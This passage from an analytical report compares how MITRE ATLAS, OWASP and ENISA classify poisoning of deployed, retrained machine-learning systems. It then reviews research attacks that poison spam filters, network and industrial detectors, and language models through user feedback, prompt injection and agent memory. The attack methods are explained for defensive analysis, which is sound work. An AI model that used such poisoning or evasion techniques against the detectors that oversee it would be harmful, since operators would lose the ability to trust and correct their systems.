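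MITRE also recommends feedback as a defence. In Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022), developers train a model towards acceptable behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and retrain it to account for failures they have observed. In that entry, MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove good behaviour the model had already learned, but doesn't mention that an attacker might stage the failures or supply the feedback. If a developer gathers either from the public, attackers can use the retraining to influence the model.

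### Tay and VirusTotal in the catalogue

MITRE titles these cases "Tay Poisoning" and "VirusTotal Poisoning" and classes both as incidents. Both happened to products in service. It classes two cases involving materials that developers obtain from outside as exercises. One is the purchase of expired domains, and the other is PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered a language model to give a false fact and uploaded it to a public site.

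The technique definitions suggest a short sequence for Tay. Users reached the model through an AI-enabled product on Twitter (T0047). If it learned from their abuse, that was Training Data Poisoning (T0020). The offensive replies then damaged confidence in the model (T0031) and Microsoft's reputation, which ATLAS records under External Harms (T0048). If Tay only repeated what people dictated, T0020 does not apply, but the reputational harm remains. In its summary, ATLAS treats Tay as having learned from users, describing it as "directly influenced by its conversations".

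The VirusTotal case involves more steps. Obtaining and repurposing the code-rewriting tool *metame* falls under Software Tools (T0016.001), and uploading the altered files fits a supply-chain compromise through data (T0010.002). When the vendors' models learned from the files, the attack became Training Data Poisoning. The supply-chain classification fits here because, unlike in the Tay case, there is a platform between the uploader and the companies that train on its data.

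The case records are less precise than a sequence of techniques. MITRE lists VirusTotal, where the files were uploaded, as the target, but the models that reportedly learned from the files belonged to antivirus vendors. An investigator who examined only VirusTotal would find the uploads but none of the affected models.

MITRE also gives each case a single date. The attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lasted from 25 to 30 December 2022, and MITRE gives the first day. For Tay it gives 23 March 2016, which loses little because everything happened within hours. For VirusTotal it gives only the year 2020, so readers can't tell from the date how long the files were in storage before a vendor trained on them, or how many refits used them.

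### No entry for federated learning

None of the tactics, techniques or mitigations in the July 2026 release mentions federated learning, so an analyst has to fit attacks on it into more general entries. A participant who falsifies the data on a phone is carrying out Training Data Poisoning. If the participant instead sends the server a false update, the closest entry is Poison AI Model, because MITRE includes "otherwise interfering with its training process" among the ways to poison a model.

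The mitigations leave a larger gap, because none of them covers how a server should judge the updates it receives in federated learning or combine them safely. The advice on access works only if a company can keep outsiders away from its models and training data, but federated learning depends on updates from outsiders' devices. A company that used only the ATLAS mitigations would therefore have to look elsewhere for defences against a dishonest participant.

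## Where do the OWASP lists place poisoning after release?

OWASP's documents differ on where they place poisoning after release. The *Machine Learning Security Top 10* has a separate entry for attacks through feedback, although its definition hardly differs from that of data poisoning. The AI Exchange, a longer guide, classifies data poisoning as a development-time threat but includes fake reviews that people enter into a running product. The 2025 list for large language models covers three stages at which poisoning can happen but omits user feedback. OWASP replaced that list in August 2026 and has another for AI agents, so a citation to "OWASP" is ambiguous without the document and year.

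### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023) is a draft, version 0.3, and its glossary contains no definitions. Three of the ten entries concern poisoning, and none has a stage label. In all three, the attacker wants the model "to behave in an undesirable way", so the definitions differ only in what the attacker manipulates.

| Entry | What the attacker manipulates | OWASP's main example | Recommended controls |
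|---|---|---|---|
| ML02 Data Poisoning | The training data | An attacker puts spam with false labels into a filter's training set | Check data and labels; secure the storage; limit access; look for anomalies; validate on separate data; combine several models |
| ML08 Model Skewing | The distribution of the training data | A loan applicant sends false feedback to a lender's system | Limit access to feedback loops; authenticate, clean and monitor feedback; compare predictions with outcomes; retrain on verified data |
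| ML10 Model Poisoning | The model's parameters | An attacker makes a bank's cheque reader take a 5 for a 2 | Regularisation (discouraging the model from fitting its examples too closely); robust design; cryptography |

In the spam example under ML02, the attacker hacks the data store, falsifies labels or bribes the labellers. The spammers who clicked "not spam" in Gmail fit ML02's definition, but the example describes an intruder or a corrupt labeller rather than an ordinary user. OWASP also describes the attacker as someone with access to the training data.

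ML08 comes closer to what happened in Gmail. In its example, a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants are creditworthy. An attacker sends the system false feedback indicating that the lender approved high-risk applicants in the past. The system adds this feedback to its training data, which makes the attacker more likely to get a loan. OWASP writes that the predictions become "skewed towards low-risk applicants", which presumably means the model starts to rate risky applicants as safe.

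The example would be clearer if the feedback concerned repayments, because a record of past approvals shows what the lender decided but not whether the decision was right.

### One false repayment, two possible entries

Suppose a lender refits its model every quarter on records of who repaid. The model approves a group of applicants if fewer than 15 percent of that group's past borrowers defaulted. Market traders defaulted on 200 of 1,000 past loans, or 20 percent, so the model will turn traders down after the next refit. A broker who earns a commission on these loans also reports the repayments, and he falsely records 80 of the defaulted loans as repaid. The recorded default rate falls to 12 percent, and the refitted model approves traders.

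This is ML02, because the broker manipulated the training data. It is also ML08, because he changed the data's distribution, meaning how often each combination of applicant and outcome occurs. Almost any change to the data that affects what a model learns also changes the distribution. Reordering the records is an exception, but it affects only programs that are sensitive to order. Changing the distribution of the training data, in turn, always requires manipulating the data. By definition alone, ML02 and ML08 are therefore nearly the same attack.

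OWASP's own example of ML08 uses false feedback, so OWASP can't have meant to separate it from ML02 by limiting ML08 to attacks on the mix of records. Under that narrower reading, the broker's false reports would be ML02. His scheme would be ML08 if he left the 1,000 records alone and arranged 600 tiny loans to traders he knows will repay. Every record would then be true, and the recorded default rate would be 200 in 1,600, or 12.5 percent.

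The controls suggest a better distinction between the entries, based on how the bad data gets in. Four of the six controls for ML08 refer to feedback, while those for ML02 mostly protect a stored data set and its labels. On this reading, the broker's false reports belong under ML08, and a bribe to a labeller belongs under ML02. The Gmail reports would also be ML08, even though OWASP uses a spam filter to illustrate ML02. It seems most sensible to treat ML08 as a type of data poisoning and to consult the controls for both entries.

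An analyst who used only ML08's controls could still miss the broker. OWASP recommends digital signatures and checksums to verify that feedback is genuine. These can show that a report came from the broker and wasn't altered, but not that the borrower repaid. Comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes won't help either if the lender gets the outcomes from the broker, since the model will predict about 12 percent and his reports will match. The lender needs a second source, such as bank statements. ML02's advice to have several people label the same data comes closer to this.

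ML02 also has a control that is hard to apply to a system that keeps being retrained. OWASP advises developers to separate training data from production data, but this lender's production data becomes its training data every quarter. The lender can still store the two separately and check whatever passes from one to the other. ML08 recommends regular retraining as a defence, which works if the new data is "verified", as OWASP specifies. If it isn't, each refit gives the broker another chance to poison the model.

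OWASP rates ML08 as easy to exploit and ML02 as moderate, which fits the idea that sending feedback is easier than breaking into a database. But the ratings are weak evidence because OWASP presents them as samples for its own scenarios, and in the ML08 table it also calls manipulating the training data "a technically complex task".

ML10 overlaps with data poisoning too. In the cheque example, the attacker either changes the parameters directly or alters images in the training set, and altering the images is ML02.

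The list mentions neither federated learning nor online learning. A false update from a participant in federated learning would fit ML10's definition best, but the controls offer little protection against it. Cryptography can stop outsiders from tampering with an update on its way to the server, but a dishonest participant can send a false update over a secure connection.

### The AI Exchange

OWASP began the AI Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", renamed it a year later and made it a flagship project in March 2025. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange as a "living publication", so citations should include the date of access.

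The Exchange groups threats into development-time, input and runtime threats. OWASP's *Input threats* also calls input threats "threats through use" and defines them as attacks in which somebody crafts inputs to a deployed system for a malicious purpose. This definition would cover a fake review that a shop's recommendation system later learns from. But the page lists only evasion, prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads), forged messages between agents, extraction of data or models, and exhaustion of resources. Someone using it as a checklist for a live product would not find data poisoning.

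OWASP instead lists data poisoning in *Development-time threats*, under the category "development-time threat". The page's introduction describes threats that arise while a system is being developed, when attackers get in through the engineering environment and the supply chain. However, the entry on data poisoning also includes "manipulating data entry in operation". OWASP's example is an attacker who creates fake accounts and enters positive reviews so that a system recommends certain products more often.

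A 2024 version of OWASP's *Development-time threats* listed this example under the same heading. The current version adds that the manipulated entries are "feeding into training data", which makes it clearer why the attack counts as poisoning.

OWASP explains elsewhere on the page that training data is usually present only during development. The exception is a model that continuously trains on data collected at runtime, where some training data sits in the runtime environment and needs protection there. For a shop that refits its recommender every night, this exception is the normal case. The label "development-time" therefore makes sense if it describes what the attacker corrupts, namely material for building a model, rather than when or where the attack happens.

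Many of the recommended controls protect the developer's premises and systems. Encrypting the training database and screening staff won't stop a fake review, because the reviewer uses the same form as any customer. OWASP's advice to store data from different sources in separate areas is more useful. One of those areas is for training data collected in operation, so the shop can check new reviews before moving them into the area where it trains the model.

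For those checks, OWASP recommends looking for records that differ from the expected pattern. Developers can remove the most unusual records and investigate the moderately unusual ones. The shop would need to do this before every nightly refit. OWASP also warns that skilled attackers can make poisoned records resemble normal ones. That probably wouldn't be very difficult with a five-star review.

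Another control distorts the training data with noise or smoothing to disrupt backdoor triggers. OWASP notes that it fails if the attacker can reach the data after the distortion, but can work against poisoned data collected at runtime. The reviewer has no access to the processed data, but fake praise doesn't rely on a trigger that the noise could disrupt.

OWASP also describes Selective Amnesia, a repair for models that already contain a backdoor. It first retrains the model on clean data with random labels, which erases both the normal task and the backdoor. A second round with correct labels restores the normal task. According to OWASP, this needs clean data equal to about 0.1 percent of the original training set, and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The operator must also remove the poisoned records, or the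 backdoor may return the next time the model is retrained.

The Exchange is more helpful on record-keeping. Its advice on suppliers covers a company's own data sources, and it recommends updating the records of where data came from at several points, including at major model releases and when new training data sets are introduced. An operator who treats each month's feedback as a new data set would therefore keep updating these records after release.

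The current version also extends data poisoning to material that a model only looks up while answering, such as documents in a retrieval database. OWASP argues that this material serves the same purpose as training data because it controls the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable argument for protecting the material, but an operator can't tell from the term "data poisoning" in this wider sense whether to retrain a model or just delete a document. MITRE's Persistence tactic has the same problem.

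For reinforcement learning from human feedback, OWASP recommends restricting access to the feedback data and tracking its versions. Old versions would help an operator undo a poisoned batch, but restricting access does little when the feedback comes from customers' votes.

The page covers online learning only in its remark about continuous training with runtime data. It does not distinguish online learning from nightly retraining, although only nightly retraining leaves much time for OWASP's checks on new records.

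Federated learning receives much more attention, mainly as a privacy measure. OWASP lists it as a development-time control because participants can keep their data on their own devices. It also warns that some of the many participants may be malicious and that the method creates more opportunities for data and model poisoning. The entry on data poisoning calls for additional controls when federated learning is used, but neither that entry nor the one on federated learning explains how a server should recognise or exclude a false update.

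### The 2025 and 2026 lists for language models

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) names three "stages of the LLM lifecycle" that attackers can target: pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding. Embedding means converting text into lists of numbers, which a program can compare to find passages with similar meanings.

Pre-training and fine-tuning change the language model's parameters, but embedding a document for retrieval does not. A company whose chatbot searches its manuals might embed new documents every night for years without retraining the model, and a planted document could affect answers the next morning. The three stages are therefore of little use to an analyst dating an attack or choosing a repair.

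The entry does not list user feedback as a source of poisoned training data. It comes closest when it mentions users who unknowingly enter confidential information that may appear in later outputs. This requires a system that keeps what users type and either learns from it or looks it up later. But OWASP is concerned here with users leaking secrets by accident, and does not consider a hostile user who wants the system to learn something false. The omission is hard to justify now that *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper on models trained on user feedback, has shown that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can change a model's behaviour for everybody.

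Two of the attack scenarios involve prompt injection, including one in which poor filtering lets an attacker insert misleading data. OWASP does not specify whether this data affects only the current answer or also becomes training data when the developer later fine-tunes the model on its conversations. The entry lists MITRE's case study on Tay as further reading but does not discuss learning from conversations.

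OWASP suggests storing the information that users supply in a searchable database, so that the operator can correct it without retraining the whole model. This would help the operator recover from poisoning by hostile users.

LLM04:2025 does not cover online learning or the memory of AI agents. It mentions federated learning once, as an example of "adversarial techniques" for testing whether a model is robust. This seems to be a mistake, since federated learning is a way of training a model. The AI Exchange instead warns that federated learning gives poisoners more opportunities.

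The current list is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August. It moves poisoning from fourth place to fifth, as LLM05:2026. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for a quarter, so the lower rank doesn't show that poisoning has become rarer.

The change in scope matters more. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security-training company, the new entry covers pre-training, fine-tuning, embedding, retrieval and "anywhere a continuous-learning pipeline ingests content without validation". HackerDNA checked the rankings and titles against OWASP's release, but doesn't claim to have checked its summaries. If this one is accurate, the 2026 list includes systems that keep learning from their users' messages, though "content" may not include a vote or a click. Invicti's *OWASP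 LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security software, also says the entry now includes attacks on fine-tuning. Neither guide mentions federated learning.

### The memory of AI agents

OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition to 9 December 2025, although the list is labelled 2026. OWASP Hub's *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial directory, includes memory poisoning among the list's subjects. According to Invicti, the LLM list is for models used as a component of an application, while the agentic list is for models that act, use tools and carry memory between sessions.

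The 2026 LLM list also covers some attacks on memory. Invicti reports that the list's entry on prompt injection now includes instructions that persist in memory, and HackerDNA reports that the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers agent memory stored in searchable form. If an AI office assistant reads a fraudulent email and saves a false bank account number for a supplier, an analyst could record this as prompt injection because of the email, as an embedding weakness if the attacker exploited the way the assistant searches its memory, or as memory poisoning under the agentic list.

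As with AI Agent Context Poisoning in ATLAS, the attack doesn't require changing the model's parameters, and deleting the saved number would prevent further payments to the wrong account. But if the developer had meanwhile fine-tuned the model on the assistant's stored notes, they would need to check the model as well as the memory.

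## Where do the ENISA reports place poisoning after release?

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) links poisoning to eight of the ten stages in a model's lifecycle, including deployment and monitoring, so it covers attacks on a product in use. However, it links label corruption to only four stages, all before release. ENISA's earlier *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) describes retraining on recent data in more detail but splits poisoning by users across several entries. Both reports use lifecycle stages rather than NIST's stages of learning.

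### Retraining in the 2020 report

The 2020 report is a catalogue of 74 threats to AI systems. ENISA divides the lifecycle into twelve stages:

1. business goal definition
2. data ingestion (obtaining the data)
3. data exploration
4. data pre-processing
5. feature selection (choosing which parts of the data the model uses)
6. model selection or building
7. model training
8. model tuning (adjusting settings that the model can't learn from its training data)
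9. transfer learning (training somebody else's finished model further)
10. model deployment
11. model maintenance
12. business understanding

ENISA places retraining under model maintenance. A model in service can become less accurate because, for example, new regulations change the meaning of its inputs or a sensor slowly deteriorates. One remedy is "window-based relearning", in which the operator periodically builds a model from recent data, as the invented malware detector does with its twelve-month window. Another is to compare the statistics of current inputs with those of the original training data and retrain only when they differ significantly. This saves computing time, but it could give attackers some influence over when the model is retrained, since a flood of unusual uploads might trigger retraining.

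An operator who retrains during maintenance must also collect data then. ENISA allows for this by describing data ingestion as either a continuous stream or a series of batches. This description doesn't specify how often the model is retrained. The malware detector, for example, could receive uploads all day and still be retrained only once a month.

The report's inventory of assets (the things that need protection), however, has no clear place for the data used in later retraining. ENISA defines training data as the "initial data" used to develop a model and assigns it to model building, model training and transfer learning, but not to maintenance.

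The inventory is also unclear about users. It lists end users under both data ingestion and maintenance, but defines them as people inside an organisation. An earlier chapter includes the general public among end users. People who use an AI system as a service have a separate entry, which covers maintenance but not data ingestion. An analyst who relied on the inventory might conclude that Gmail's users supply no data to the filter.

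ENISA assumes in a footnote that the data sources are protected and secure. This is a poor assumption when data comes from a public upload form. ENISA also doesn't apply it consistently, because the threats it lists include compromised data suppliers and untrusted sensors that gain permission to update a data set.

### Several names for poisoning

At least seven of the 74 threats involve poisoning or have names that suggest it.

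| Entry in the 2020 report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserting false data into the training set or validation set |
| Label manipulation or weak labelling | Wrong or imprecise labels |
| Overloading/confusing labelled dataset | Adding random examples until the model is useless |
| Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets | Planting a trigger in the training data |
| Reduce effectiveness of AI/ML results | Misuse of a service, including inputs that "de-train" the model |
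| Model poisoning | Replacing the whole model file with a poisoned one |
| Online system manipulation | Replacing the model with one that contains a backdoor |

ENISA's definition of data poisoning suits retrained systems in one respect, because it covers attackers who insert data through legitimate access as well as those who exploit weak authentication. It doesn't specify who has legitimate access. That includes anyone with a Gmail account as well as an employee with a password, so the definition covers ordinary users better than MITRE's reference to a training pipeline.

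The definition also includes the validation set, which developers use to tune a model. If an operator takes training and validation data from the same month's uploads, the attacker's files may be in both. Tuning could then favour whichever version of the model has best learned what the attacker wanted.

The entry on reduced effectiveness is the closest match for Tay because it mentions end users who "de-train" a model by modifying its inputs. The same entry covers users who misunderstand what a service can do. An analyst who searched the catalogue for "poisoning" wouldn't find this entry. Someone looking for attacks on online learning might open "Online system manipulation", which concerns a swapped model, not learning from users.

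ENISA's 2020 report covers accidents as well as attacks. It lists label manipulation under malicious activity, unintentional damage and malfunctions. This is useful for hazard analysis because a spam filter learns the same thing from a false report whether a spammer filed it deliberately or a customer clicked the wrong button. But customers' mistakes are less likely to favour one sender.

### Eight stages out of ten

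For the 2021 report, ENISA reduced the catalogue to six main threats and seven narrower ones. The report defines poisoning as an attack that alters data or a model to change an algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction, for example to sabotage its results or insert a backdoor. In its example, an attacker tells an image recogniser on a massive scale that pictures of dogs show cats. The definition does not limit poisoning to a particular stage.

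The lifecycle in this report has ten stages: data collection, data cleaning, data pre-processing, model design, model training, model testing, optimisation, model evaluation, model deployment and monitoring. ENISA treats data creation as outside the lifecycle, so a spammer's false report enters the lifecycle only when the operator collects it.

| Threat | Stages at which ENISA considers it likely |
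|---|---|
| Poisoning | All except model testing and model evaluation |
| Label modification, a form of poisoning | Data collection, data cleaning, data pre-processing, model training |
| Evasion | Monitoring |

In the row for evasion, ENISA assigns the attack to monitoring and not to deployment, even though evasion requires a working model that receives inputs. Deployment must therefore mean putting a model into service, and monitoring must mean the period in which people use it. ENISA also assigns poisoning to monitoring, and so recognises that it can happen to a live product.

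It is less clear what kind of poisoning ENISA expects during that period. The definition includes alterations to a model, so ENISA may have meant an intruder who tampers with a model in service. It may also have meant users who feed false data to a system that learns from them, but the row for label modification makes this less likely. The Gmail spammers supplied false labels to a filter in daily use, so if ENISA had been thinking of such users, it would have had good reason to assign label modification to monitoring too.

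An analyst could defend the table by treating each refit as a new pass through the lifecycle. A false report made in October would then belong to data collection for November's filter. This is a sensible way to use the table, but by the same reasoning all other poisoned data would also move out of monitoring, leaving only tampering with the model itself there.

Because of this difference, an analyst responsible for a live spam filter who checked only the threats listed under monitoring would see poisoning but not label modification. They could miss the one vulnerability that ENISA lists for label modification, the use of unreliable sources to label data. Gmail's sources, for example, included spammers.

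### Vulnerabilities and controls

ENISA lists eleven vulnerabilities for poisoning in general. Several concern data, such as using uncontrolled data, relying on unsafe data or models from elsewhere, and failing to detect poisoned examples. Others include poor management of access rights, no check for poisoning, and no indicators of how the model should normally behave. ENISA matches each with at least one control, and this table shows the controls that matter most for a retrained system.

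| Control | What the operator does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Control all data used by the model | Assesses sources, protects the data, looks for anomalies and makes sure that whoever supplied a label is trustworthy | All ten |
| Ensure reliable sources are used | Assesses how far to trust suppliers of data, labels and models | Data collection; model design |
| Clean the training data | Removes suspicious examples | Data cleaning; data pre-processing; model training |
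| Enlarge the training data | Dilutes the poisoned examples | Data collection; data pre-processing |
| Choose a more resilient design | Combines models trained on different samples of the data, for instance | Model design |
| Check the model for poisoning | Tests the model itself rather than its data | Model evaluation |
| Monitor indicators of proper functioning | Watches for sudden changes in behaviour | Monitoring |

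The first control is the most useful for feedback because it applies throughout the lifecycle and includes the people who supply labels. Its suggested techniques include the accuracy test that Nelson and colleagues introduced and having a person examine important data. But ENISA suggests the same techniques for its control on cleaning the training data, which it assigns only to stages before release.

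ENISA also recommends checking a model for poisoning before it goes into production and "then on a regular basis", but assigns this control only to model evaluation. Its example is STRIP, which disturbs the model's inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. If an input contains a backdoor trigger, the prediction tends to stay the same. This works only on inputs that contain the trigger, so for the invented malware detector, a similar test would have been more likely to detect the poisoning if run on the files that arrived on 20 June than if run in early April. ENISA warns that STRIP may take a very long time and may be impractical for large data sets.

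Enlarging the training data can counteract the dishonest broker's false reports in the invented lending example. Those reports left 120 recorded defaults in 1,000 loans to market traders, or 12 percent, which is below the lender's limit of 15 percent. Suppose the lender obtains records of another 1,000 loans to traders from an honest source, and 200 of those borrowers defaulted. The combined data then has 320 defaults in 2,000 loans, or 16 percent, and the model turns traders down again.

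However, ENISA suggests data augmentation for this control, which often means adding slightly altered copies of existing examples. If the lender copied every record once, it would also copy the broker's false ones, and the default rate would stay at 12 percent. ENISA advises operators to make sure the sources of added data are reliable, and notes that enlarging the dataset helps more against attacks on a model's general performance than against backdoors.

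None of these controls guarantees protection. ENISA acknowledges that adaptive attackers can get past some of them, and that researchers don't generally evaluate such defences in a standardised way.

### Federated learning as a privacy measure

ENISA recommends federated learning to reduce the risk of data breaches and assigns this control to model design and model training. Neither the recommendation nor the entries on poisoning include a warning that a participant could send a false update.

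Such an update fits the 2021 definition of poisoning because it alters the model, and model training is one of the eight stages. It doesn't fit the 2020 definition of model poisoning, which requires the attacker to replace the whole file. Keeping data on participants' devices protects privacy but makes the controls for poisoning harder to apply, because an operator can't easily check that data for anomalies or "control all data used by the ML model". ENISA discusses trade-offs between security and performance, but not this trade-off between security and privacy.

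### Later ENISA work and the AI Act

In its 2023 framework of good practices for AI security, ENISA described the two reports as guidance but acknowledged that they "do not fully cover the entire AI life cycle". ENISA's Advisory Group still cited the 2020 report in an opinion paper when discussing what the agency should do about AI (ENISA, 2025). A citation to "ENISA" may therefore lead to either the narrow definition of model poisoning from 2020 or the broad definition of poisoning from 2021.

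EU law treats feedback loops separately from poisoning. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which here means manipulating pre-trained components. If the lender's model turned all traders down, the lender would collect no new evidence about them, and the next refit would repeat the old pattern. This would be a feedback loop without an attacker, while the broker's false reports are data poisoning. Both affect the model through the quarterly refit, so the lender would have to check for both. According to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed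 the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

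## What happens when a system is retrained on data from its own use?

In experiments, researchers have attacked systems that are retrained on data from their own use. They made a spam filter block legitimate mail, kept detectors on a computer network and in a water-treatment plant from noticing attacks, and made a language model favour a false statement. Some of these attacks required only the ability to send email or vote on a chatbot's answers, but those on industrial detectors required knowledge that few outsiders have.

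### The retraining loop

Each retraining cycle has seven steps, and an outsider can influence most of them.

| Step | What the operator does | How an outsider can influence it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Stores inputs and users' reactions | Submits inputs, votes or reports | An account, a mailbox or a sensor |
| Selection | Chooses which records to use | Makes a record look informative, or ordinary enough to pass a check | The same, plus some idea of how the operator chooses |
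| Labelling | Gets labels from people, a rule or the model itself | Votes, or fools whoever or whatever supplies the label | Ordinary use |
| Merging | Adds new records to older ones | Sends enough records to make up a large share | Many accounts or a lot of traffic |
| Retraining | Fits the model to the merged data | Only through the data | None, unless the attacker is an intruder |
| Testing | Checks the new version | Gets bad records into the test data too, if it comes from the same log | As for logging |
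| Release | Replaces the old version | Tries out the new version to see whether the attack worked | Ordinary use |

Labelling can be the most expensive step. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling new malware requires an expert to take the program apart by hand or a long run in an isolated environment, and neither method can keep up with the number of new files. Operators therefore often label only the files they expect to improve the model most. A cheaper option is to label by rule, for example by counting an email as legitimate if nobody reports it. Operators can also use the model's own predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels.

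Operators commonly retrain a model in one of two ways. In a cold start, they discard the old model and fit a new one to all the available data. In a warm start, they continue training the existing model on the new examples. The choice affects repairs because a cold start on cleaned data removes the influence of poisoned records, while a warm start keeps the old parameters and any effect those records had on them.

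One method in ENISA's 2020 report is to retrain only when the data has changed, which requires a second program, called a drift detector, to detect the change. An attacker then has to account for both the drift detector and the classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests two drift detectors alongside malware classifiers. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. Results from an experiment on a classifier alone may therefore not apply well to a system that uses both.

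### How an evasion attempt becomes poisoning

Suppose a mail filter counts every delivered message as legitimate unless a recipient reports it within a week. A spammer sends 1,000 messages with new wording, and 300 get past the filter. Recipients report 60 of them. After a week, the other 240 enter the training data as legitimate mail, and when the operator next retrains the filter, it becomes more likely to let that wording through.

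On 5 October, sending these messages was evasion, a deployment-stage attack. On 1 November, the same messages changed the filter's parameters, so they were also poisoned training data, which NIST places in the training stage. Both labels correctly describe the spammer's single action.

Strictly speaking, this may not count as data poisoning, because the spammer may only have wanted the messages delivered. An early taxonomy avoids part of this problem. Nelson and colleagues call an attack "causative" if the attacker can influence the training data and "exploratory" if they don't influence the learned classifier. Under those definitions, the October messages become causative once the operator trains on them. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, describes exploratory attacks as taking place "post-training", which is ambiguous when training happens every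 month.

An attacker can also use evasion to reach the training set. Some operators retrain their filter only on emails it misclassified. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to design emails that the current filter misclassifies and that also damage the next version.

Malware authors have a similar opportunity. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often upload early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and change the code until no scanner detects it. If an antivirus company trains on those uploads and treats undetected files as harmless, the final version becomes a mislabelled training example.

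Having an expert label the files would correct this, but only for files the operator selects, and the operator may not select a file that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence. With pseudo-labels, a file that evades detection automatically gets the wrong label, because the model that misclassified it also labels it. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a method for updating malware detectors with pseudo-labels, warns that an attacker could use poisoned files to reinforce the model's mistakes, but it doesn't test this. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* notes that existing methods for continually updating such detectors don't account for deliberate attacks.

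### Poisoning a spam filter with correctly labelled spam

Data can poison a system even when its labels are correct. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter, and the filter learned to associate those words with spam. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), the filter's precision, the percentage of messages it marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

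Nelson and colleagues developed this into a stronger attack on SpamBayes in 2008. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. Their attacker could write the body of an email but couldn't choose its label, and the organisation always correctly labelled the attack emails as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the raw score is

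*s* / (*s* + *h*).

A score near 1 suggests spam. SpamBayes then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the most informative scores in a message.

In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the word "tender" appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones. That is 0.02 percent of the spam and 0.4 percent of the legitimate mail, so the word's spam score is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.4), or about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain a whole dictionary. After retraining with those emails labeled as spam, "tender" appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2 percent, and its score rises to about 0.83. The scores of thousands of other words rise too, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam.

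Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on real messages from a public collection based on the Enron email archive. Adding 101 attack emails (1 percent of the total) to 10,000 training messages made the filter useless. A list of words from online discussion groups worked better than a dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The attacker's 1 percent share is a little misleading, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2 percent of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message size might have stopped them. Nelson and colleagues suggested that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they didn't test this.

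The focused version of the attack, which might block a competitor's bid for a contract, used 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. That is 6 percent of the inbox's original size, though the paper gives 16 percent, apparently by mistake. An attacker who guessed only 30 percent of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60 percent of cases.

The scenario involved weekly retraining, but the experiments tested a single update, so they don't show whether the damage would grow or fade over later cycles.

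### Shifting a network's idea of normal traffic

Gradual poisoning exploits repeated retraining. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for unusual traffic on a large computer network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It learned these patterns from past traffic and raised an alarm when new traffic didn't fit them.

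The attacker wanted to flood a target with traffic without triggering the detector. A week before the flood, they added irregular junk traffic along the same route. The detector had no labels distinguishing junk from legitimate traffic, so it came to treat large swings on that route as normal.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on measurements from Abilene, a US research network, taken every five minutes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. Adding an average of 4 percent to the traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10 percent raised the rate to 24 percent. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5 percent each week for three weeks, floods had a 50 percent chance of going unnoticed. The researchers called this a "boiling frog" strategy because each week's poisoned traffic makes the next increase look less unusual.

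In *Antidote*, published a year later, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence for this type of detector. It replaces PCA with a similar method that is less sensitive to extreme values, which makes the detector much harder to poison.

### Detectors that select their own training data

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies a retraining loop like the one in NIST's plant example. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It raises an alert when the real readings differ from its reproduction by more than a set threshold for long enough.

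In this scenario, the operator retrains the detector only on readings that raised no alert. The detector therefore decides what counts as normal in its own training data. An attacker can't simply insert the readings of a planned attack, but can approach them in small steps:

1. The attacker works out false sensor readings about halfway between normal ones and those of the planned attack.
2. If these would raise an alert, the attacker tries a smaller change.
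3. The attacker sends readings that pass, and the operator retrains the detector on them.
4. Starting from these readings, the attacker repeats the process until the planned attack no longer raises an alert.

Each batch of false readings is both evasion of the current detector and poisoning of the next one.

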